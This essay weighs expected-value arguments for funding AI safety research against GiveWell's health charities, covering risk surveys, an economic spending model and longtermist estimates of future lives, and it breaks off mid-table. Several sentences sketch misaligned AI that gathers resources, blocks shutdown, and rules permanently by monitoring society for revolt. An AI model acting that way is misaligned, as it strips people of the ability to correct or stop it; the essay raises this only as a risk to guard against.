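# Expected-value comparisons in AI safety: should the long-run future outweigh harm to people alive today?

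## What is compared, and the terms the comparison needs

Expected-value comparisons in AI safety weigh the good a funder can expect from lowering the risk of an AI catastrophe against the good the same money would do elsewhere. In the usual case, the funder has $1 billion to spend on either research that aims to make advanced AI systems safe or the global health charities that save the most lives per dollar. The charities would almost certainly save many people. The research most likely won't affect whether a catastrophe happens, but if it prevents one, it protects everyone the catastrophe would have killed, and perhaps all the generations that would have followed them.

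The result of the comparison depends on which losses the funder counts. A present-lives calculation counts only harm to people alive today. A long-run calculation also counts the loss of long-run potential, which is the value that humanity and its descendants could still realise if no catastrophe occurs, including by settling space. The long-run total can be larger by many orders of magnitude, and most of the controversy is about whether it should determine the funder's decision.

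A billion dollars is a realistic sum here. GiveWell, which looks for the programmes that save or improve the most lives per dollar, directed $427 million to them in the year to January 2026 and expected its grants to approach or exceed $1 billion in 2026, according to its *Metrics Report 2025*. Its largest single donor has historically been Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Coefficient Giving has also funded work on AI risk, so at least one funder has had to divide its money between that work and GiveWell's programmes.

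### Expected value

The expected value of an option is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Suppose a clinic has money for one of two treatments. The established treatment will certainly save 2 patients. The experimental one has a 10% chance of saving 30 patients and a 90% chance of saving nobody, so its expected value is 0.1 × 30 + 0.9 × 0 = 3 lives. A clinic that maximises expected value picks the experimental treatment, even though there is a 90% chance that 2 patients will die whom the established treatment would have saved.

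The 3 is an average, and no clinic ever saves exactly 3 patients this way. Over a thousand such choices, a clinic that always took the gamble would save about 3,000 people, and one that never took it would save 2,000. This long-run difference is much of what makes the rule attractive in ordinary policy. It is a weaker reason to follow the rule in a choice that comes only once, and humanity has only one history in which an AI catastrophe does or does not happen.

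### Existential catastrophe and its probability

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or any other permanent loss of most of what humanity could have achieved. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, explains why the term should not be defined as extinction alone. That definition would include humanity's inevitable eventual extinction, as well as its evolution into a flourishing successor species, in which nothing of importance would be lost. It would exclude a nuclear war whose few survivors lived at subsistence level and never rebuilt a technological civilisation, and a totalitarian regime that used advanced technology to hold power permanently while most future people lived badly. Greaves therefore considers definitions based on the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. A drawback is that nobody could be sure at the time that such a catastrophe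 had happened, because a dictatorship that looks permanent might still fall.

The wide definition matters for the comparison because it includes catastrophes that don't kill the people now alive. A takeover that ended human control of the future but left everyone alive would add no deaths to a calculation that counts only present lives, but it would add an enormous loss to a long-run calculation.

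The danger at issue is misaligned AI, an AI system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If such a system became far more capable than people, it could gather resources and block attempts to shut it down, since both help with almost any goal. It could eventually kill humanity or permanently suppress it.

The baseline risk is the probability of catastrophe if nobody funds the project under review. It includes the effect of any safety work that other funders, companies and governments would do anyway. The absolute risk reduction is the number of percentage points by which the project lowers the baseline risk, and the relative risk reduction is the share of the baseline risk that it removes. A project that lowers the risk from 10% to 9% achieves an absolute reduction of 1 percentage point and a relative reduction of 10%.

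### The running example

Every step of the comparison uses the same example, with risk figures from *The case for strong longtermism* (Greaves and MacAskill, 2021), a philosophical defence of the view that effects on the far future matter most in today's most important decisions. Greaves and MacAskill estimate at least a 0.1% chance that AI will cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction, or worse, over the coming century. They also estimate that $1 billion of carefully targeted spending would prevent at least 1% of the cases where the catastrophe would otherwise happen. Using the lower bound of each estimate, the spending lowers the probability from 0.1% to 0.099%. The absolute risk reduction is therefore 0.001 percentage points (0.1% × 1%), or 1 in 100,000.

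Of 100,000 imagined centuries that all begin like this one, 99,900 have no AI catastrophe, with or without the money. In 99, a catastrophe happens despite the money, and in the remaining one, the money prevents it.

This figure is an assumption. Greaves and MacAskill write that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for the cost-effectiveness of AI safety work. The 0.1% has some basis, because they set it well below the 1–10% that they report as the usual range of expert judgment. The 1% is their own estimate, and they cite nothing for it. They had in mind spending on policy as well as on technical research, and their catastrophes include an authoritarian government that uses AI to entrench itself permanently. The running example simplifies this by assigning the whole effect to safety research. They also wrote when the field was small. Open Philanthropy, by their account the only major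 foundation with a focus on the subject, was spending under $30 million a year on it, and they call this neglect crucial to their argument. As the field grows, the next billion dollars may well achieve less.

Another of their cases shows the difference between relative and absolute reductions. They take the risk that a pandemic causes human extinction within a century to be about 1 in 22,000, and suppose that spending $250 billion on health systems would cut it by 1%. This is the same relative reduction as the AI spending achieves, but the absolute reduction is 1 in 2.2 million, which is 22 times smaller than that from the AI spending, for 250 times the money.

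The evidence on saving lives today is much better. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities*, updated in September 2025, gives the average cost of saving a life through each of four programmes that GiveWell funded in 2022–2024: $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for medicine to prevent malaria, $4,500 for cash incentives for childhood vaccination and $5,500 for mosquito nets. (Greaves and MacAskill used nets, at about $4,000, from an older GiveWell estimate.) Many good studies support the supplements, the malaria medicine and the nets, and one good study supports the cash incentives. The costs per life are still estimates. In an explanation of its method, GiveWell (2017, last updated April 2025) warns that they have many limitations and that its recommendations also depend on other considerations.

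The running example uses the lowest of the four figures, $3,500, at which $1 billion saves about 286,000 lives. This favours the charities. Vitamin A supplementation could hardly absorb $1 billion at that price, since GiveWell directed only about $28 million to it in its 2025 metrics year. Across all its grants that year, GiveWell expects to save about 86,000 lives with $427 million, or about $5,000 each, though some of the money went to programmes with other aims. A longer record also suggests a higher cost per life. In *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025), Coefficient Giving estimates that the more than $1 billion it had earlier committed to GiveWell's recommendations has saved over 100,000 lives. If safety research comes out ahead at $3,500 per life, it also does so at these higher costs, but if it falls narrowly short, the choice of figure may be the reason.

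| Quantity | Value | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| Budget | $1 billion | Round figure |
| Baseline risk of AI catastrophe, this century | 0.1% | Assumption from Greaves and MacAskill |
| Relative risk reduction | 1% | Assumption from Greaves and MacAskill |
| Absolute risk reduction | 0.001 percentage points (1 in 100,000) | Product of the two assumptions |
| Cost of saving a life through a health charity | $3,500 | Estimate by GiveWell, lowest of four |
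| Lives the charities would save | About 286,000 | Budget divided by cost |

### The product that decides the comparison

Write *p* for the baseline risk, *d* for the absolute risk reduction and *L* for the value lost in a catastrophe, counted in lives. If nobody funds the research, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With the research, it is (*p* − *d*) × *L*. Subtracting one from the other leaves *d* × *L*:

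**expected benefit of the research = absolute risk reduction × value lost in a catastrophe**

The funder compares this product with the number of lives the charities would save with the same money, here about 286,000. With *d* at 1 in 100,000, the two are equal when *L* is about 28.6 billion lives. Safety research has the higher expected value only if a catastrophe would destroy more lives than that. If the charities need $5,000 to save a life, the threshold falls to 20 billion.

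The baseline risk no longer appears in the formula. Two funders who put the danger from AI at 10% and 0.1% reach the same answer if they agree on *d* and *L*. In practice the baseline still affects the estimate of *d*, as it did above. With the same relative reduction of 1%, *d* would be a hundred times larger for a baseline of 10% than for one of 0.1%.

The formula includes only the research's effect on the probability of catastrophe, so it leaves out smaller accidents that the research might prevent. *d* is a net figure, from which the funder has already subtracted any chance that the research makes matters worse. For the charities, the formula includes the lives saved but not the consequences that follow over later centuries. Greaves and MacAskill leave those consequences out as well. They grant that distributing nets could be the best way to improve the far future, but they think it unlikely.

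Because the benefit is a product, a large enough *L* can make up for any *d*, however small. The dispute over fanaticism is about whether a funder should accept this. Fanaticism is the thesis that any sure good is worse than some tiny probability of a large enough good.

### Three claims that come apart

People who argue about the long-run calculation often treat three claims as one: that the future matters, that it accounts for most of the total expected value, and that we should base our decisions on that total.

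The mildest of these claims is that the future counts. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley state it as the principle that the moral importance of what happens does not depend on when it happens. A weaker version is that future welfare matters, but less the later it comes. The difference is important because Greaves and MacAskill concede that even a modest discount for time alone would defeat their argument.

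The claim that the future dominates the sum requires a very large *L* and present actions whose effects last. Greaves and MacAskill defend it as axiological strong longtermism ("axiological" because it concerns what is valuable, and not yet what anyone ought to do). They hold that in the most important decisions people face today, every option that is near-best overall is also near-best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the next hundred years or so. They argue for this only in a few kinds of decision, including how a society spends money not committed to a particular cause. Greaves and Tarsney, in *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, hold that the standard arguments establish only a minimal form of longtermism, and they leave open whether a more expansive form is more plausible.

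Many people think that duties, rights and promises can forbid a person from doing whatever produces the most value, or excuse them from doing it, so we need a further argument to show that the sum should decide what we do. Greaves and MacAskill argue that a person ought to choose an option close to the best when a great deal of value is at stake, the best option breaks no serious moral constraint, and it asks comparatively little of them. Few moral theories deny this. Most people reject Kant's view that one may not lie even to save a friend's life, and most accept that in wartime citizens may have to give up comforts they would normally be entitled to. Choosing between two charities breaks no promise and violates nobody's rights, so the conditions seem to hold for that choice.

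Some philosophers reply that very small expected benefits to individuals do not add up to a duty, however many individuals there are. Greaves and MacAskill think this reply would rule out too many duties. A Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War could offer any particular other person only a tiny expected benefit, and so can a voter in a general election, yet in at least some such cases the person plainly ought to act. Greaves and MacAskill admit in a footnote that these examples have a weakness, since none of them involves giving up the chance to save many identified people. A funder who chooses safety research over health charities comes closer to doing that. The funder can be nearly sure that the vitamin A would save hundreds of thousands of children, though "identified" may be too strong a word because nobody can tell beforehand which children they would be. Neither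 the soldier nor the voter gives up anything comparable. The argument from high stakes is weakest here, and a reader could accept every number in the long-run calculation and still reject the conclusion for this reason.

The steps of the comparison follow the formula. The first estimate of *L* includes only people alive today, and the second adds the future that a catastrophe would prevent. The next two steps correct *L*, one for whose welfare counts and what an AI takeover would destroy, the other for later risks and how many people would live. The step after that estimates *d*, the figure with the least evidence behind it. Both factors are needed before asking whether expected value should decide when the probability is tiny, what other decision rules would recommend, and what follows for donations, public budgets and the pace of AI development.

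## Counting only the people alive today

The value lost in a catastrophe is easiest to estimate when only people alive today count. There are about 8.2 billion of them, and the simplest assumption is that a catastrophe would kill them all. In the running example, $1 billion of safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe by 1 in 100,000, which saves 82,000 lives in expectation, at about $12,200 each. The health charities save about 286,000 lives with the same money, about 3.5 times as many.

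The research saves more expected lives than the charities if it reduces the absolute risk by more than 286,000 ÷ 8.2 billion, which is about 3.5 in 100,000, or 0.0035 percentage points. If the charities need $5,000 to save a life, the threshold falls to 2.4 in 100,000. A funder doesn't have to be very alarmed about AI to expect a reduction of that size. If the research removes 1% of the baseline risk, it matches the charities when that risk is 0.35%.

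| Baseline risk | Absolute reduction, if research removes 1% of the risk | Expected lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (running example) | 1 in 100,000 | 82,000 | $12,200 |
| 0.35% | 3.5 in 100,000 | 287,000 | $3,500 |
| 1% | 10 in 100,000 | 820,000 | $1,220 |
| 10% | 100 in 100,000 | 8.2 million | $122 |

The table uses a 1% relative reduction in risk throughout, though the same money might well remove a smaller share of a large risk than of a small one.

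The figure of 82,000 lives is close to the maximum under the running example's assumptions. Greaves and MacAskill's 0.1% includes catastrophes that leave people alive under a permanent dictatorship, which add no deaths. If only half of the catastrophes were lethal, the cost per life would double to $24,400. The 0.1% also covers a whole century, and few of today's people would still be alive for a catastrophe eighty years from now. A funder who counts years of life would put the charities further ahead, because the vitamin A programmes save small children, while the average victim of an extinction would be an adult.

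### What people pay to avoid a small risk of death

Governments face a similar problem when they decide whether a safer road junction is worth its cost. Many use the value of a statistical life, which is the amount people will pay for small reductions in their risk of death, scaled up to one expected death avoided. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death among them, so the value of a statistical life in this group is $10 million. These people have put a price on a small risk, not on certain death, which few of them could pay $10 million to avoid.

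The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021; version effective from March 2026) values a statistical life at $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The department raises the figure as prices and real incomes rise. Economists who write about AI risk often use a round $10 million.

At $12,200 per life saved, safety research costs about 1/820 of the $10 million benchmark. That comparison values all 8.2 billion people at the American rate, and the US government would be very unlikely to spend its budget on that basis. If it counted only the roughly 340 million people who live in the United States, the $1 billion would save 3,400 of them in expectation, at about $294,000 each, which is still only about 1/34 of the benchmark. Shulman and Thornley use this kind of arithmetic to argue for government spending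 on catastrophe prevention.

The same research is therefore good value compared with American road safety but poor value compared with vitamin A. The two comparisons differ because the value of a statistical life measures what people in a rich country will pay for their own safety, while the charities' cost per life is what a donor must spend to prevent a death among people who have very little. A government spending its citizens' money to protect them has reason to use the first figure, and a donor who is free to help anyone has reason to use the second.

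### How much a whole society should spend

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses the value of a statistical life to work out what share of its income a society should spend on reducing that risk. Jones, an economist at Stanford, starts with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP, mostly by staying at home, to limit the deaths. He uses the comparison to show that the question is an ordinary one about paying to avoid death, but he does not rely on it to set the amount, since there is little reason to think that 4% was right. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per person ($85,000).

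In the model, a representative person has an income *y* and spends part of it, *x*, on reducing the risk. The rest, *c* = *y* − *x*, is consumption. At the end of the first period, which lasts about ten years, AI kills everyone with probability δ(*x*), and this probability falls as *x* rises. The person chooses *x* to maximise

**u(*y* − *x*) + (1 − δ(*x*)) × β × *V***

where u is the utility, or satisfaction, from consumption in the first period, *V* is the utility of the rest of the person's life if they survive, and β is a discount for its coming later. Spending is at its best level when one more dollar moved from consumption to safety would gain exactly as much as it costs:

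**u′(*c*) = −δ′(*x*) × β × *V***

On the left is the utility of the last dollar of consumption. On the right is the fall in risk which that dollar would buy, multiplied by the value of surviving. Jones multiplies both sides by *x*/δ(*x*) and rearranges. With *s* for the share of income that goes to safety, the condition becomes

**s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life**

Effectiveness here is an elasticity, the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones suggests it is at least 0.01. At 0.01, 1% more spending would reduce a 1% risk to 0.9999%. He assumes a 1% risk over the next two decades. He measures the value of life in years of consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years of consumption for an average American, at $56,000 a year. Multiplying the three numbers gives 0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%, so Jones concludes that it could be optimal to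 spend at least 1.8% of GDP.

This rough figure is based on a fixed effectiveness, but effectiveness changes with the amount spent. For the full solution, Jones assumes that half of the risk cannot be removed by any amount of money, and that spending one year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Each further dollar removes less than the one before. With a starting risk of 1% and ten years in which to act, the best share to spend is 15.8% of GDP a year, which brings the risk down to 0.67%. The share falls to 8.3% if the starting risk is 0.5% or if the value of life is $5 million instead of $10 million, and to 5.9% if money can remove only a fifth of the risk.

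Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. The best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the runs and zero in 33.1%. The zeros come from cases where the risk is small and money does little to reduce it. From his baseline, the best share drops to zero if money is five times less effective, or if the risk is 0.1% (the baseline risk in the running example) instead of 1%.

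None of these results gives any weight to future generations. Jones can include them by adding a term to *V*. He supposes that people today care about one future generation, equal in number to the present population, and that each of its members has a life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old American. Even this one generation, which is very small compared with the futures longtermists have in mind, almost doubles the best share, from 15.8% to 29.5%. In the simulations, the average rises from 8.1% to 18.4%, and the proportion of runs with no spending falls from 33.1% to 15%.

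All these percentages seem to rest on a mistake in units, however. By Jones's own figures, removing all the risk that money can remove is worth 60% of one year's GDP. Yet spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years costs 158% of one year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. No one who valued their life at $10 million would accept that deal. The equations compare the loss of one year's consumption with the safety bought by ten years of spending. If the loss is counted in all ten years, the same equations give an optimal spending level of zero at a risk of 1%, or at any risk below about 2.4%. The optimal level is 8.3% of GDP when the risk is 5%, and 15.8% when it is 10%. The rough result shrinks too, because the 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, which is about $1,000 per American in total, or $100 a year for a decade.

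The correction weakens Jones's conclusion that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios even if future generations count for nothing. He repeats that conclusion in the abstract of the published book chapter. At a risk of 1%, his baseline no longer gives a selfish case for spending, and adding the one future generation brings the best share back up to about 5%. The method and the three-factor condition still hold, but the answer now depends heavily on whether the risk is nearer 1% or 10%.

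The result depends just as heavily on how much spending reduces the risk. With US GDP at about $29 trillion, Jones's baseline implies that the first $1 billion lowers the risk by about 1 in 8 million, roughly one-eightieth of the reduction assumed in the running example. This is why the running example easily passes the US government's test, even though its risk is only a tenth of that in Jones's baseline, which fails the test once the costs are counted in full.

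### What forecasters and researchers think the risk is

Estimates of the baseline risk come mainly from surveys. These surveys cover different groups of people and define catastrophe differently, and many of the catastrophes they describe would leave most people alive.

| People asked | Event | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| AI experts in a forecasting tournament, 2022 | Human extinction caused by AI, by 2100 | 3% |
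| Superforecasters in the same tournament | The same | 0.38% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity, with no date | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | The same | 10% |
| AI experts, May–June 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | 2% |
| The same experts, if AI progress is rapid | The same | 10% |

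*Forecasting Existential Risks* (Karger et al., 2023) describes the tournament. Superforecasters are people with an unusually good record of predicting world events, and their median was about an eighth of the experts'. These forecasts predate ChatGPT, so they are now mainly of historical interest. Still, the superforecasters' median of 0.38% is just above the 0.35% at which a 1% relative reduction matches the charities. The baseline in the running example is lower than the median of this relatively unworried group.

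The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading venues and asked the extinction question in several forms. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 researchers answered the general form, which has no deadline, and that their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%. A minority gave very large numbers, which pulled the mean well above the median.

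AI Impacts asked the question again in December 2024 and published the answers in September 2026. The median had doubled to 10%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report on the survey, while the mean had moved only to 18.3%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, Hanania gives the lower and upper quartiles as 1% and 25%, and says that when a field disagrees this much, outsiders have no consensus to trust.

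The 10% figure is uncertain for several reasons. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies, a response rate of about 10%, and researchers who worry about extinction may have been more likely to reply. On the other hand, AI Impacts thinks its sample probably has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less in the venues it drew on. Wording also has a large effect on some of the other answers. In 2024 the researchers gave 2042 as the date by which machines have an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2098 for the automation of every occupation, which sounds much the same. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports an even larger gap, of more than 69 years, between two such questions in the earlier survey. Since rewording a question can move their answers by half a century,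 the researchers probably don't have precise views on extinction either.

The worst problem with using the AI Impacts question to count present lives is that it combines extinction with disempowerment. A researcher who thinks AI will probably take control but let people live could answer 50% while expecting hardly any deaths.

The 2026 figures in the table fit the calculation better because they are about deaths. They come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a report on the ninth wave of its panel of AI experts. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The experts' forecasts for the rapid scenario are 1% by 2030, 5% by 2050 and 10% by 2100, so half of the risk falls after 2050, when fewer of today's people will be alive.

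Suppose that $1 billion of research removes 1% of the risk of catastrophe by 2100, and that the catastrophe would kill exactly 10% of a population of 8.2 billion, roughly the minimum toll that qualifies. In the rapid scenario, the research saves 820,000 lives at about $1,220 each, which is less than the charities' cost per life. In the slow scenario, it saves 164,000 lives at about $6,100 each, which is more than the charities' cost. The same experts made both forecasts, and the difference in result depends only on how fast AI improves before 2030.

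Other recent figures are harder to use. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that more than 270 experts, surveyed by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm from AI within five years if developers add no further safeguards. The survey counted harm as catastrophic if it reached a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. A million deaths is about one eight-thousandth of the toll in the running example, and a costly cyberattack that killed nobody could qualify. A Swedish newspaper asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely extinction, or a comparable loss of control, was before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers in Gothenburg answered between 60% and 80%, others thought the risk low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group thought too little is known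 for any estimate.

Individual researchers' public estimates tend to be much higher than the survey medians. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects several from September 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% without a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. These people know the technology well, but they are also the ones who chose to speak. Audiences can be self-selected too. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience's median answer was around 50% on nearly the same question to which AI researchers had answered 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* gives self-selection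 as one likely reason for the difference.

The surveys don't establish a probability, because there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the answers against. They show that a baseline of 0.1% is well below what most respondents believe. Someone who defers to the surveys will usually arrive at a baseline above 0.35%, even after discounting heavily for selection and for catastrophes that don't kill people. The surveys don't support the 1% relative reduction, because none of their questions was about what research can achieve.

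### What safety work receives now

Philanthropic spending on AI safety has grown quickly. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for the whole field in 2017. *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, shows individual funders directing many times that amount. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, directed over $60 million to reducing AI risk in 2025. Its total since 2018 rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026, an increase of about $177 million in six months. The foundation Macroscopic planned to give up to $100 million in 2026, though not all of it for AI safety. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $34 million in 2025, including about $29 million (86%) for AI work, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, was on course to more than double its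 2025 figure.

Some of these sums overlap, since one funder's grant may pass through another, but the total for 2026 must be at least several hundred million dollars. The billion in the running example would therefore be a very large addition. It could not all go to projects like those funded now, and the last hundred million would probably achieve less than the first.

The field is still tiny relative to national income. In *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), Impatient_Longtermist (2025) points out that 1% of US GDP is roughly $290 billion. Even the corrected version of Jones's rough result, $100 a year from each American, would come to $34 billion a year. In the December 2024 survey, 72% of researchers wanted more safety research.

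The philanthropic figures leave out spending by governments and AI companies. The companies' contribution includes computing power, and outsiders cannot easily tell how much of it goes to safety. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) assumes for his model that a laboratory gives 5% of its compute to safety. He notes that OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by 2023 to aligning superintelligent AI, and that Bengio and colleagues called in 2024 for at least a third of AI research budgets to go to safety and ethical use. He also warns that safety research is hard to tell apart from work that makes models more capable, and that some research does both. Actual and ideal spending are therefore both uncertain, and so is the gap between them. A gap of any size would show only that society as a whole spends too little, and a donor with $1 billion would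 still have to ask what that sum would do.

### When future people change the ranking

Many funders can choose between safety research and the charities by counting only the people alive today. On this count, anyone who expects $1 billion of safety research to lower the risk of extinction by clearly more than 3.5 in 100,000 should prefer it to the charities. If the baseline risk is 10% and that spending achieves a relative reduction of 1%, the research is almost 30 times as cost-effective as vitamin A. Including the far future would widen the margin without changing the choice.

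At the other end, a government that pays up to $10 million to prevent a death needs its $1 billion to save at least 100 lives. If the government counts everyone in the world, reducing the risk by 1 in 82 million is enough. If it counts only Americans, the reduction must be about 1 in 3.4 million. Research that reduces the risk by less than these amounts isn't worth the public money unless people not yet born also count.

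The calculation is less clear for safety measures that slow AI down, because people alive today also stand to gain from the technology. Any lives lost to the delay count against the lives the measures save. In an earlier paper, "The AI Dilemma", Jones found that fairly large risks of extinction can be worth taking if AI also makes people live longer.

Between the two thresholds, from about 1 in 82 million to 3.5 in 100,000, safety research is worth a rich government's money but saves fewer people than the best charities. The running example, at 1 in 100,000, falls in this range, so the donor's choice depends on whether people who would live later if a catastrophe were prevented count, and on how many there would be.

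## Adding the future that a catastrophe would prevent

Extinction would kill 8.2 billion people and prevent all future births. If only people alive today count, the running example's $1 billion of safety research saves 82,000 lives in expectation, against 286,000 for the health charities. The research would match the charities if extinction ended or prevented 28.6 billion lives, about 20.4 billion of them in the future. That many people would be born in about two centuries at ten billion births a century, slightly fewer than Greaves and colleagues expect in this one. A funder who counts future people equally and expects humanity to last that long therefore has a reason to choose the research, without speculating about space or distant millennia.

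Longtermists think humanity could last for a very long time. They estimate that the research's expected benefit exceeds the harm to people alive today by a factor of thousands or even trillions, so most objections to the individual numbers seem too small to change the result.

### The premises

The argument that the present-lives calculation understates the stakes needs seven premises:

1. If no catastrophe occurs, the expected number of future lives is vast (empirical).
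2. An existential catastrophe would permanently prevent or ruin nearly all of those lives (empirical).
3. People can lower its probability now (empirical).
4. The future lives would on average be worth living (partly empirical and partly moral, since it depends on how people will live and on what makes a life good).
5. The date of a life makes no difference to how much it matters (moral).
6. The absence of a good life is a loss comparable to a death, and such losses add up (moral).
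7. When outcomes are uncertain, the value of an option is its expected value (a principle of choice under uncertainty).

Permanence matters because the effects of most actions fade. Greaves and colleagues compare this to a golf ball on a windy putting green. The wind keeps moving the ball, so a small push makes no lasting difference unless the ball drops into a hole, where it stays. Extinction would be permanent in this way because humanity would almost certainly not evolve again. Greaves and MacAskill argue that rule by a superintelligent AI would also be permanent, since the system could copy itself indefinitely and monitor all of society for signs of revolt.

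To support the premise about dates, Greaves and colleagues compare saving one person from torture in ten years with saving two people from it in a hundred. Saving the two seems clearly better. People reasonably prefer a pound now to a pound later because they expect to be richer later and need the pound less, but pain doesn't become less bad as incomes rise.

A small departure from this premise changes the result. Suppose ten billion people are born in every century forever, and a funder discounts each life by 1% for every year before it begins, purely because it comes later. The entire future then adds only about 10 billion lives to the 8.2 billion people alive today. The research saves 182,000 lives in expectation, which is still fewer than the charities save. With a discount of 0.1% a year, the future adds 100 billion lives and the research saves over a million. The research overtakes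 the charities when the discount rate falls below about 0.5%.

The premise about absent lives is the most disputed, and the next step of the comparison covers objections to counting people who may never exist. Greaves and MacAskill adopt the premise for their calculations by equating value with total welfare, but they argue that their conclusion also holds on several other views. The later essay *Beyond Existential Risk* also says that strong longtermism requires neither utilitarianism nor the total view.

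### How many lives the future could hold

Most of the numbers in this debate come from Newberry's *How many lives does the future hold?* (2021). Newberry found no earlier serious attempt to estimate the expected number of future lives. He multiplies the length of each possible future, in centuries, by the number of lives it could support per century.

If humanity stays on Earth, its past survival gives one estimate of how long it could last. *Homo sapiens* has survived for over 200,000 years, which would be surprising if the yearly risk of natural extinction were high. This record suggests that humanity can expect at least another 87,000 years before a natural extinction. Other mammal species typically last around a million years or more, mass extinctions come every 30 to 100 million years, and the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. Newberry uses a million years, or 10,000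 centuries, as a cautious figure. The United Nations projects a population of about 11 billion in 2100. If each person lives for about a century, that makes roughly 10 billion lives per century. Over 10,000 centuries, the total is 10¹⁴, or 100 trillion, lives, about a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived.

Humanity may destroy itself long before nature does. Newberry replies that technology could also protect people from natural dangers, and that the two possibilities don't cancel out. An early end can only reduce the number of future people to zero, while long survival could raise it a thousandfold. Greaves and MacAskill calculate that a 50% chance of no future people halves the expected number, while a 1% chance of a trillion lives per century for 100 million years multiplies it by 100. Treating extinction as a one-time risk simplifies the calculation, but the risk recurs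 every century, and correcting for this can change the result substantially.

Greaves and colleagues calculate the same 10¹⁴ differently. They suppose a 0.1% chance that humanity lasts for the full billion years, with ten billion lives per century. Such a future would contain 10¹⁷ people, and a thousandth of that is 10¹⁴. Their whole expected value comes from a scenario that they assume is 99.9% likely not to happen.

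Settling space raises both factors. The Sun emits about two billion times as much light as reaches the Earth, so Newberry supposes that the Solar System could support two billion times as many people, around 2 × 10¹⁹. He expects such a civilisation to last between a million years and the five billion left before the Sun becomes a red giant, and takes 2.5 billion as the average. That gives about 10²⁷ lives. Beyond the Solar System, the Milky Way has at least 100 billion stars, and stars will keep forming for some ten trillion years. Nobody has shown that people can live permanently away from Earth, but there is no known physical obstacle, and the Voyager probes have left the Solar System using 1970s propulsion.

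The last step is to include digital minds, which would be conscious persons running on computers. Greaves and MacAskill believe that the leading theories of consciousness allow for them. Newberry assumes that each would need about 20 watts, like a human brain, and that together they could use 1% of the available sunlight. The Earth alone could then support about 10¹⁴ of them at once, ten thousand times its biological population.

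| Scenario | Duration (centuries) | Lives per century | Future lives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 10⁴ | 10¹⁰ | 10¹⁴ |
| Earth, digital minds | 10⁴ | 10¹⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
| Solar System | 10⁸ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁷ |
| Solar System, digital minds | 10⁷ | 10²³ | 10³⁰ |
| Milky Way | 10¹¹ | 10²⁵ | 10³⁶ |
| Milky Way, digital minds | 10¹¹ | 10³⁴ | 10⁴⁵ |

The table gives the figures as Greaves and MacAskill print them, but the biological figure for the Milky Way seems to contain an error. Newberry says that he multiplies the capacity of the Solar System by the number of stars. That gives 10¹⁹ × 10¹¹ = 10³⁰, so the total should be about 10⁴¹ lives, 100,000 times the printed figure. The error appears in both papers, probably because it is hard to have a feel for numbers this large. It doesn't affect the three estimates that Greaves and MacAskill go on to use.

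These are sizes of possible futures, and to get an expected number you have to weight each one by its probability. The largest future with any appreciable probability then accounts for nearly the whole total. Greaves and MacAskill ask whether you would be more surprised to learn that civilisation had spread across many solar systems or to win the lottery. Anyone who would be less surprised by the first should give it a non-negligible probability. They conclude that any reasonable estimate of the expected number is at least 10²⁴. They also use two much lower numbers, so that the case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities of speculative futures.

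| Estimate | Expected future lives | Beliefs that would produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Main | 10²⁴ | For example, a 0.1% chance that biological people fill the Solar System |
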